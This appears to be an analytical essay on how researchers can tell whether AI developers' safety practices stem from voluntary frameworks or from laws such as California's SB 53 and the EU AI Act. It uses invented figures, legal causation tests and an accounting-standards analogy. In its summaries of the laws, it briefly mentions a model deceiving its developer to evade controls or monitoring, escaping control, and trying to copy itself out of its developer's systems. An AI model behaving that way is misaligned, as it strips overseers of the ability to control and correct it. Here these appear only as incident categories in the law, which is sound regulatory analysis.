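# Separating the effects of voluntary AI safety frameworks from the effects of laws that require them

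## Voluntary safety frameworks and the laws that now require them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, when no law required it to, and most of the other leading developers followed within eighteen months. The European Union's AI Act has imposed risk-management duties on the largest developers since August 2025, and California has required them to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026.

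This makes it hard for researchers to identify why a company acted as it did. Suppose a developer tests a new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and delays the release because of the result. In 2024, the obvious explanation was the developer's own policy. In 2026, the same conduct could follow from the policy, the law or both, and the company's documents may read the same in each case. Researchers need to separate these causes to determine whether the laws have changed anything and how much effect the voluntary frameworks had before them. The details of each law matter because each leaves different decisions to the developer.

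### What a framework contains, and how the practice spread

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. The developer names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. It commits to evaluations, which test whether a model has reached the threshold or is close to it, and describes the safeguards it will put in place if the tests show this. Some safeguards keep thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Others, such as filters on questions and answers, keep users from getting harmful help. The rest of the framework covers governance, meaning who in the company decides, who checks the decision, and how the company may change the framework.

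One threshold in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic's tests could not rule out that a model had this ability, the policy required the company to tighten security for the model's weights and strengthen barriers against misuse.

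OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies. The companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. In all, twelve developers published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of February 2025, in time for the Paris summit.

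The commitments in these documents were voluntary. Each developer chose its own and could change them, and no authority could punish a breach. But developers were under outside pressure, because governments had publicly asked for the frameworks and set a deadline. The EU's AI Act had also entered into force in August 2024, a year before its duties for these models began to apply, so the companies that published for the Paris summit already had binding requirements ahead of them.

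### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The statute defines two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework duties apply only to this upper tier, the covered developers.

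The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about through expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

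A covered developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The statute sets no standard that the developer must meet on these topics. The developer still decides which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them, and what result is good enough, and the statute requires no minimum amount of outside testing.

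Once a covered developer has published its framework, breaking it is a violation of state law. In its comparison of the laws, updated in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the commitments in such a framework as legally binding. So even when a developer chooses its own commitments, the law requires it to keep them. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to comply with. Some companies may respond by separating their promises from their legal filings. Anthropic, for one, keeps a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy.

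Developers can also revise their frameworks. A covered developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", which the statute does not define, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not bar a revision that weakens a commitment, as long as the company publishes its reasons. A developer can therefore legally drop a commitment by changing the text before it acts. The publication requirement helps researchers trace causes because it creates a dated record of what the company changed and its stated reasons.

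The ban on misleading statements covers more than the framework. No frontier developer, large or not, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A covered developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, so it could also affect promises made outside the legally required document. The company need not keep such a promise, but it takes a legal risk if it falsely claims to be keeping it.

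The remaining duties produce information, though much of it stays out of public view:

- When a covered developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.
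- Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. Officials will therefore hold some of the best evidence of what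 developers do under the law, and outside researchers will have to work from published frameworks and transparency reports.

A covered developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public or fails to report an incident. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, and the publicity and legal costs of a lawsuit may worry a company more than the fine. OpenAI has already faced a state lawsuit after an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

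In SB 53's findings, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", which they called an industry best practice, but that not all developers were providing reporting that was "consistent and sufficient". Because this comes from the legislators who wrote the law, it is strong evidence that SB 53 did not cause the biggest companies to create their frameworks. It is much weaker evidence about conduct, since a company can publish a framework and neglect it, and the finding does not address how faithfully developers had followed theirs.

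The bill moved closer to existing practice as it went through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped the independent audits that the bill would have required from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, foreign and voluntary approaches through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Such a law will often require what a developer would have done anyway, so any effect it does have is hard to detect.

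Its defenders see the discretion it leaves developers as intentional. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

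### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European rules have two layers, one of which is the AI Act, a binding law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that normally begins at 10^25 training operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue test. The European Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft and intrusion, and track and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a safety framework as such.

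The framework comes from the second layer, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter explains how a developer can meet the Act's duties. Signing is optional. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show the Commission that it complies by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". A signatory that abandoned the Code would still have to meet the Act's duties and find another way to prove that it did.

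The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that maximum is far higher than California's $1 million. In the year between those dates, no regulator could fine developers for breaching the duties. The dates alone do not show whether a company that changed its conduct that year was obeying the law, preparing for enforcement, or following its own policy.

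The Code sets out what a framework must contain and what the developer must do under it in much more detail than SB 53. A signatory must explain how it decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable and who inside the company is responsible for managing it. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53's list of risks omits. A signatory's security goal must at least cover protection against non-state outsiders and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Signatories should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days.

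Even so, many of these provisions depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and signatories still set their own thresholds. The Code also requires less public disclosure than SB 53. A signatory gives its framework to the AI Office, and has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, doing so is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

The table shows which parts of a safety framework each regime now in force fixes.

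| Regime | Existence | Content | Adherence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer must publish a framework | Ten topics; the developer chooses the substance | A legal duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yearly review; published justification within 30 days of a material modification |
| EU AI Act alone | No duty to have a framework | No rules for the document; direct duties to evaluate, mitigate, secure and report | No duty tied to a framework | No rule |
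| EU Code of Practice | Signatory must write one and share it with the AI Office | More detailed, including how the signatory judges a risk acceptable | Signatory must implement its framework | Signatory updates it as appropriate |

California's strongest rule requires developers to follow their own frameworks, while the Code's strongest rule concerns what those frameworks should cover. SB 53 is therefore more likely than the Code to have consequences for a developer that drops a practice its framework described. A new passage on harmful manipulation in a framework is more likely to result from the Code.

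### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since used it as one. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments as a substantial overhaul that brought the act close to California's law.

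The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the same compute and revenue thresholds and repeats the finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics, which may leave less room for general language. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A covered developer must also file a disclosure statement about its ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs.

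Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework duties and audits begin on January 1, 2028. Under the act's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency provisions. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit will show whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. That is still more than outsiders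 can establish now, when most of what they know about adherence comes from the developers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a patchwork or a national standard. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere. The second reading fits the framework requirements better, since the ten topics are nearly identical in all three laws. The laws differ mostly on audits, deadlines and whistleblowers, whom New York's act does not protect. As of early December 2026, however, California's is the only state framework requirement in force. A developer could have made changes this year in anticipation of the other two requirements, but neither yet obliged it to.

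### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt, or override, these state laws, and SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Donald Trump has pressed for a single national standard. His executive order of December 11, 2025, directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but such an order does not repeal state statutes. Jung (2026) concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan deal.

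Several drafts would supply one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws so sweeping that the bill would do net harm as written. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

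None of these drafts had become law by early December 2026. The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive for now, though they think a federal standard has become possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Some skeptics of heavier rules support the Californian model. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules would fall behind the technology.

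Preemption would also help show which safety practices developers follow voluntarily. If Congress displaced SB 53 without imposing its own framework requirement, developers could drop any practices they had kept only because California required them. The practices they retained would be better evidence of their own motives than anything they publish now. This evidence would still be imperfect, because a developer that offers its models in Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act and might find it simplest to keep the same practices everywhere.

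## What it means to credit a voluntary framework when a law also applies

Crediting a safety framework with a developer's conduct means claiming that the developer would have acted differently without it. Statisticians treat such a claim as a comparison between potential outcomes, the results that the same unit, here a developer, would produce under different conditions. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a cause as the difference between two potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both, because a unit can be in only one condition at a time, and Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Researchers get around it by assuming that a unit observed at two dates would otherwise have behaved the same, or by comparing averages across units in different conditions. Both methods rest on assumptions that usually cannot be confirmed from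 the data.

Y(v, l) denotes a developer's conduct under one of four conditions, where v is 1 if the developer has a framework it set itself and 0 if not, and l is 1 if a legal duty applies and 0 if not. Anthropic was in condition (1, 0) at the end of 2023 and has been in (1, 1) since January 2026.

A framework's effect is then Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) without a law and Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) with a law in force. The law's effect on developers that already had a framework is a different quantity, Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). The claim that the voluntary frameworks never did anything is about Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), which evidence from 2026 does not measure directly.

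Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative, so anyone using this notation has to describe what a zero stands for. A developer with no published framework in 2024 might have tested its models informally or not at all. The framework looks more valuable when the alternative is no testing.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They give the share of a developer's model launches that would follow full testing for dangerous capabilities.

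| | No legal duty | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| No self-set framework | 40% | 80% |
| Self-set framework | 70% | 85% |

The framework adds 30 percentage points (70 − 40) before the law applies and 5 (85 − 80) afterward. The law adds 15 points for a developer that already had a framework and 40 for one that had none.

Together the two causes add 45 points, and there is no single correct way to divide them. Counting the framework first gives it 30 points and the law 15, while counting the law first gives the law 40 and the framework 5. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets only 10.0%,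 however much cough it might cause by itself.

One remedy is to average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be counted. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) gives this method a causal basis. In the invented example, the average gives the framework 17.5 points and the law 27.5. These shares add up to 45 and don't depend on which cause is counted first, but they don't predict the effect of removing either one. Abolishing the framework would lower the total by 5 points if the law stayed and by 30 if the law had already been repealed.

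The order matters because the two causes overlap. Epidemiologists measure this overlap with the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines it as the outcome with both causes, minus the outcome with each alone, plus the outcome with neither. Here it is 85 − 70 − 80 + 40, or −25, so together the two causes raise the outcome by 25 points less than the sum of their separate effects.

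A small effect today therefore does not show that the effect was small earlier. The framework's contribution falls from 30 points to 5 because the law now requires most of the testing that the framework used to bring about, even though nobody has changed the framework or begun to take it less seriously. If a developer dropped a testing commitment in 2026 and went on testing exactly as before, that would be good evidence that the commitment had become redundant, but weak evidence that it had no effect in 2024.

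### The missing comparison

Of the four figures, the 80% for a law without a framework is the hardest to observe. California requires every covered developer to have a framework, so a covered developer that obeys the law cannot be in the condition (0, 1). Holland's model requires that each unit could have been exposed to either condition, and the law rules one of them out. A developer that broke the law by publishing nothing would not fill the gap, because its conduct would mostly be evidence about companies that break laws.

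Europe comes closer to supplying the comparison, because the AI Act alone does not require a framework. But Meta, which declined to sign the Code of Practice, had already published its own framework. Treating l as either on or off is also a simplification in both Europe and California. The European duty varies by degree because signing the Code gives a developer a presumption of conformity with the Act, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains. In California, smaller frontier developers have some of the law's duties but not the framework duty.

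Researchers therefore have to redefine v. They can compare frameworks with strong self-set content to frameworks that contain little beyond the legal minimum, rather than comparing developers with and without a framework. The legal minimum is low in California, where a developer could probably meet it with a document that covers all ten topics but commits the developer to very little on any of them.

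The new comparison measures only what stronger promises add once the law requires a document of some kind. It also has a selection problem, because a company that writes demanding commitments is probably more cautious to begin with and might test more than its rivals even if it had promised no more than they did. Following one company as its commitments change removes some of this difference, but whatever led the company to change its text may also have changed its conduct. *Silent Revision* (2026) notes that developers still revise their frameworks now that the documents have legal force, so a researcher has to match each launch to the version that applied on that day.

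### Laws that enforce a developer's own promises

SB 53 mainly requires a developer to keep its own promises, so if the developer promises little in its framework, the attorney general has little to enforce. The invented 80% figure was based on a different assumption, that the law itself requires most of the testing.

If the law alone raised full testing from 40% to only 45%, and the other three invented figures stayed the same, the framework would add 40 points with the law in force (85 − 45) and 30 without it. The interaction contrast becomes +10, so the two causes reinforce each other. The state gives the developer a reason to keep the promise the developer wrote. Averaging over the two orders now gives the framework 35 points and the law 10.

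In both versions, developers with frameworks tested 70% of their launches before the law and 85% after it. Even exact knowledge of those two figures wouldn't show whether the framework now adds 5 percentage points or 40, because that depends on how much developers would test under the law without a framework, and every covered developer that obeys the law has one. Researchers therefore have to rely partly on what the law requires. The first version, where the law makes the framework redundant, is more plausible if the law prescribes the practice in detail, while the second, where the law reinforces the framework, is more plausible if the law enforces whatever the developer wrote. The EU Code has elements of both kinds of law.

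### When either cause would have been enough

Averages also don't explain why a particular launch turned out as it did. In *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss a man who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. With two causes that are each present or absent, there are sixteen ways a person could respond to the four possible combinations. If neither cause ever prevents the outcome, an assumption they call monotonicity, only six remain.

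Monotonicity for launches means that neither the framework nor the law ever stops a developer from running tests it would otherwise have run. Under this assumption, the original invented figures limit how common each kind of launch can be.

| When the launch would follow full testing | Share of launches |
|---|---|
| In every condition | 40% |
| If either the framework or the law applies | 25–30% |
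| Only if the law applies | 10–15% |
| Only if the framework applies | 0–5% |
| Only if both apply | 0–5% |
| In no condition | 15% |

At least a quarter of launches are therefore overdetermined, meaning that the framework and the law would each have produced the testing alone. An average effect also may not explain why a particular launch was tested. The law raises testing by 15 points among developers with a framework, but of the launches fully tested with both causes in place, 82% (70 out of 85) would have been fully tested without the law, and 94% (80 out of 85) without the framework. Luo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a study of job training, which raised incomes on average even though most of the people who earned high incomes after it would have done so anyway.

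Courts have long experience with overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough to produce the same harm. English and American courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the standard counterexample, in which two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Neither fire was necessary, so under the but-for test neither burned the house, a result judges have found absurd. The same reasoning would imply that when a policy and a law are each enough to bring about a round of tests, neither caused it.

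The NESS test avoids this result by counting a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. According to *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré published the underlying idea in 1959, and Richard Wright developed and named it in 1985. For a launch, one sufficient set might consist of the framework's testing rule, staff who follow it, and executives who do not overrule them. Without the rule, that set would no longer be sufficient, so the framework is a cause. Another sufficient set might contain the legal duty, lawyers who insist on compliance, and the same executives, which would make the law a cause as well.

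Suppose a release committee needs two of three votes to order more testing, and all three members vote for it: the head of safety because of the framework, the general counsel because of the law, and the head of sales because large customers expect it. No single vote was necessary or sufficient alone, but each still counts as a cause under the test because it completes a sufficient set with either of the others, as Wright and Puppe show with a similar three-vote example. Commercial pressure like that from these customers, along with ordinary caution, is part of why the invented developer tests 40% of its launches with neither a framework nor a law.

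Timing can change which cause gets the credit. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, only the first is a cause, although the second would have been enough. Lawyers call this preemption, which is unrelated to federal preemption of state laws. A safety team might finish its tests in March because the framework requires them, when the compliance department would have ordered the same tests in April to comply with the law. Only the framework caused those tests, because they were finished before the law led anyone to order them. An outsider who reads only the framework and the transparency report cannot distinguish this case from one in which the framework and the law both caused the tests, but dated internal records might show which happened.

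Some courts and scholars try to fix the but-for test by describing the outcome in more detail, asking whether the house would still have burned at that moment and in that way. Wright and Puppe object that enough detail makes anything a cause. If the description of an injury mentions the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury as described. In AI testing, though, some details matter in themselves. If the law alone would have led to a week of internal tests, and the framework added a month of access for outside evaluators, the framework made the testing deeper, even though some testing would have happened anyway. Researchers can use such details honestly if they decide which ones matter before they look at the case.

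The NESS test identifies contributors, so it suits giving credit, but it does not predict what would happen if one of them were removed. Both fires burned the house, and putting out only one would not have saved it. Predicting the effect of repealing a law still requires the but-for comparison.

### Motive and cause

A company's explanation of its own conduct is mainly evidence of its leaders' motives, which can differ from the but-for cause. Executives may think of a test as company policy even though they would have cut it from the budget if the law had not required it. Or they may cite the law to impatient colleagues even though the policy alone would have led the company to run the test.

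SB 53's whistleblower rules similarly separate whether a reason contributed to an action from whether the action would have happened without it. An employee who sues over retaliation must first prove that conduct the statute forbids was a "contributing factor" in the action against her, according to the statute's text in AGORA. The developer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The developer bears this burden because it has better access to the evidence.

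Nobody has placed a comparable burden on developers that credit their own frameworks. A developer that says "We ran these tests because our policy requires them" may be describing its motive accurately, but it might have run the tests without the policy. A law can also affect what a company does without being anyone's motive. If a legal duty led a company to hire twenty more evaluators two years ago, those evaluators may now test models out of professional habit and never think about the law.

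### Anticipation

In Holland's model, measuring a law's effect by comparing developers before and after it applied requires assuming temporal stability, meaning that the outcome without the law does not depend on when it is measured. That assumption is doubtful for AI because models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, which alone could have led developers to test more. Anticipation, in which developers change their conduct because a law is coming, adds a separate bias.

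In the original invented example, developers with frameworks might raise their testing from 70% to 78% in the last year before the law to prepare for it. A before-and-after comparison would then credit the law with 7 points instead of 15. If the researcher treats the 78% as purely voluntary, the framework would get credit for 38 points instead of 30, including the 8 that came from preparing for the law.

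Anticipation can also have the opposite effect. A developer that expects its promises to become enforceable may weaken them in advance, which lowers the "before" figure and makes the law look more effective than it is. Companies may also publish frameworks in the hope of making legislation seem unnecessary. In that case, the prospect of a law helped cause the frameworks, so some of the credit for conduct that looks voluntary belongs to the legislature.

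The usual remedy is to take the baseline from a time before anyone expected the law, but here there is almost no such time. Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, almost a year before it took effect, and the EU's AI Act had entered into force the previous August. Before that August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only leading developers that had adopted frameworks, and even they could already expect the European law. Evidence about what frameworks did when no law was expected has to come from those three companies over less than a year, or from another industry.

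### Crowding out and its opposite

Crowding out occurs when a legal requirement weakens a company's own motive for a practice. Staff who used to test for dangerous capabilities because they feared them may come to treat the tests as paperwork and do only what the lawyers need. The law's measured effect is then its direct effect minus this loss of motivation. In the invented example, the 15-point gain could be 25 points gained from the threat of penalties minus 10 points lost to weaker motivation.

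A law could just as conceivably strengthen the company's own motive. A legal duty can give a safety team more influence in arguments with product managers. It can also bind competitors to some of the same practices, so that a careful company has less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. The net gain in this case might again be 15 points.

The testing rate does not distinguish these cases while the law is in force, but it would after a repeal. If a developer's motive had weakened, its rate might fall to 60%, below the 70% it had before the law, while a developer whose motive had grown might stay at 75%. Commitments beyond the legal minimum may show earlier signs. If developers let those decline soon after a law takes effect, crowding out is one possible explanation.

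A company may also weaken its safety promises because the law penalizes broken ones, even if its executives care about safety as much as before. In that case, lawmakers could restore the promises by protecting voluntary commitments from liability. That protection would do little if the executives had lost their motivation to prioritize safety. Competition could cause the same decline even without the law.

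Crowding out also invalidates the ranges in the table of launches above. Those ranges assume monotonicity, which fails if the law makes some developers skip tests they would have run voluntarily.

### Voluntary frameworks as a cause of the law

Voluntary frameworks and the laws that require them are not fully separate causes, because the frameworks helped to shape the laws. California's legislators described them as an industry best practice and then made them compulsory. Voluntary practices can also affect what developers must do under SB 53, which requires covered developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If enough developers voluntarily adopt a new kind of test, the rest will have to address it in the frameworks that the law requires. One company's voluntary commitment can therefore affect a rival's conduct through the law.

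Ferguson and colleagues deal with the same structure in medicine. Diet affects the risk of stroke both directly and through blood pressure. To estimate what would have happened if everyone had eaten well, a researcher has to let blood pressure change with diet. Likewise, a researcher asking what would have happened if no developer had ever published a framework has to consider what the law would then have looked like.

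How much credit the frameworks deserve depends heavily on whether the same law would have passed without them. In the original invented figures, testing is at 85%. If the law would have passed anyway, testing without the frameworks would be at 80%, so they deserve credit for 5 percentage points. If there would have been no law, testing would be at 40%, and they deserve credit for 45 points. With even odds of a law, the expected figure is 60% and the credit is 25 points.

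Some of the law's effect is therefore due to the frameworks, but to the practice of the whole industry rather than to any one developer's framework. A single developer scrapping its framework in early 2025 would hardly have stopped SB 53. The frameworks may also have made the law weaker. Without an industry practice to copy, legislators might have done nothing, or they might have written stricter rules. If the frameworks persuaded them that disclosure was enough, then the frameworks are partly to blame for the loss of testing that a stricter law would have required. The text of the statute can't settle this, because it shows that legislators used the frameworks as a model but not what they would have done without one.

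### Whether the distinction matters

A regulator who has to decide whether a particular model was adequately tested does not need to know why the developer tested it. Testing is what protects the public, and the same testing makes a launch equally safe whether the developer acted out of conviction or out of fear of the attorney general. Likewise, if 85% of launches follow full testing, that figure is the same whether the framework or the law deserves the credit.

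It fails as a way to predict what developers will do under other conditions. Some of their work is already outside the law's reach. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Developers below the revenue threshold have no framework duty. In these cases, conduct depends much more on what the company has decided for itself.

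Governments also withdraw legal duties. In January 2025, Executive Order 14179 revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the result as a vacuum that SB 53 has only partly filled. The invented developer's current figure of 85% does not show how far it would fall if Congress displaced SB 53. It would fall to 70% if the framework survived intact, to 60% if the law had crowded out part of the developer's motive, and to 40% if the developer dropped the framework along with the law.

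The distinction also affects where advocates should focus. If the law already requires most of what a framework would add, persuading a covered developer to promise more will achieve little, and advocates would do better to focus on developers and activities the law does not cover. But if the law mainly enforces what developers choose to promise, stronger promises from covered developers matter more than they did before the law passed.

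## An earlier case: accounting standards that were voluntary before they were required

Accounting researchers have studied a similar change with far more companies. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are a common set of rules for company accounts, which many countries now use in place of national rules. A 2002 EU regulation required listed companies to use IFRS in their group accounts from the 2005 fiscal year, to make the accounts more transparent and easier to compare (Brüggemann, Hitz and Sellhorn, 2013, *Intended and unintended consequences of mandatory IFRS adoption*). Before that, Germany and some other countries had let companies adopt IFRS by choice, while the United Kingdom and others had not. So by 2005 some European companies had already chosen the standards, and others adopted them only because they had to.

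Much of the research looked for effects in the stock market. When a company reveals little about itself, anyone trading its shares risks dealing with someone who knows more. Dealers protect themselves by widening the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell a share. Better accounts should narrow the spread and make the shares more liquid, meaning easier and cheaper to trade.

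### Early adopters as a comparison group

Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, studied 26 countries that made IFRS compulsory. Their data ran from 2001 to 2005 and included more than 3,100 companies that switched only when the law required it. They began by comparing these forced adopters with companies in countries without such a law. Between 2004 and 2005, the share of trading days on which a company's share price did not move, a sign of thin trading, fell from 31.2% to 27.7% among forced adopters and from 35.2% to 33.8% in the comparison group. The decline was therefore 2.1 percentage points larger among forced adopters. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of worldwide trends that affect both groups equally, but not the effects of other changes in the IFRS countries that year.

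Companies that already used IFRS offer a way to check for those other influences. They operated in the same countries in the same year, but the law did not change their accounting standards. In the notation used earlier, they moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1), while forced adopters moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the standards themselves improved liquidity, the forced adopters should have gained more than these companies in 2005.

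In fact, they gained less. The table shows the estimated changes in trading costs, the total cost of buying a share and selling it again. The median cost before adoption was 4.23% of the price, or $423 on a $10,000 investment. One basis point (0.01 percentage points) equals $1 on that investment.

| Group | When it switched to IFRS | Change on switching by choice | Change when IFRS became compulsory |
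|---|---|---|---|
| Early voluntary adopters | Before their country announced the requirement | No significant change | −61 basis points |
| Late voluntary adopters | Between the announcement and the requirement | −47 basis points | −34 basis points |
| Forced adopters | When the requirement took effect | Not applicable | −12 basis points |

Trading costs fell by 12 basis points for the forced adopters and by 61 for the early adopters. If every group had responded equally to whatever else changed in 2005, the difference would mean that IFRS raised trading costs by 49 basis points. It is more likely that the groups did not respond equally.

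Daske and colleagues considered several reasons why early adopters gained from a law that required what they already did. Their accounts might have become more useful once other companies used the same rules, but tests did not provide statistical support for this. Many countries had also strengthened enforcement and corporate governance along with the mandate, and companies that were already inclined to be open may have responded more to those reforms. The law may also have made the early adopters' choice more credible. Some had published accounts under both IFRS and national rules, and until then could have gone back to national rules alone. SB 53 could make an AI developer's framework more credible in the same way.

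### Why early adopters differed from the start

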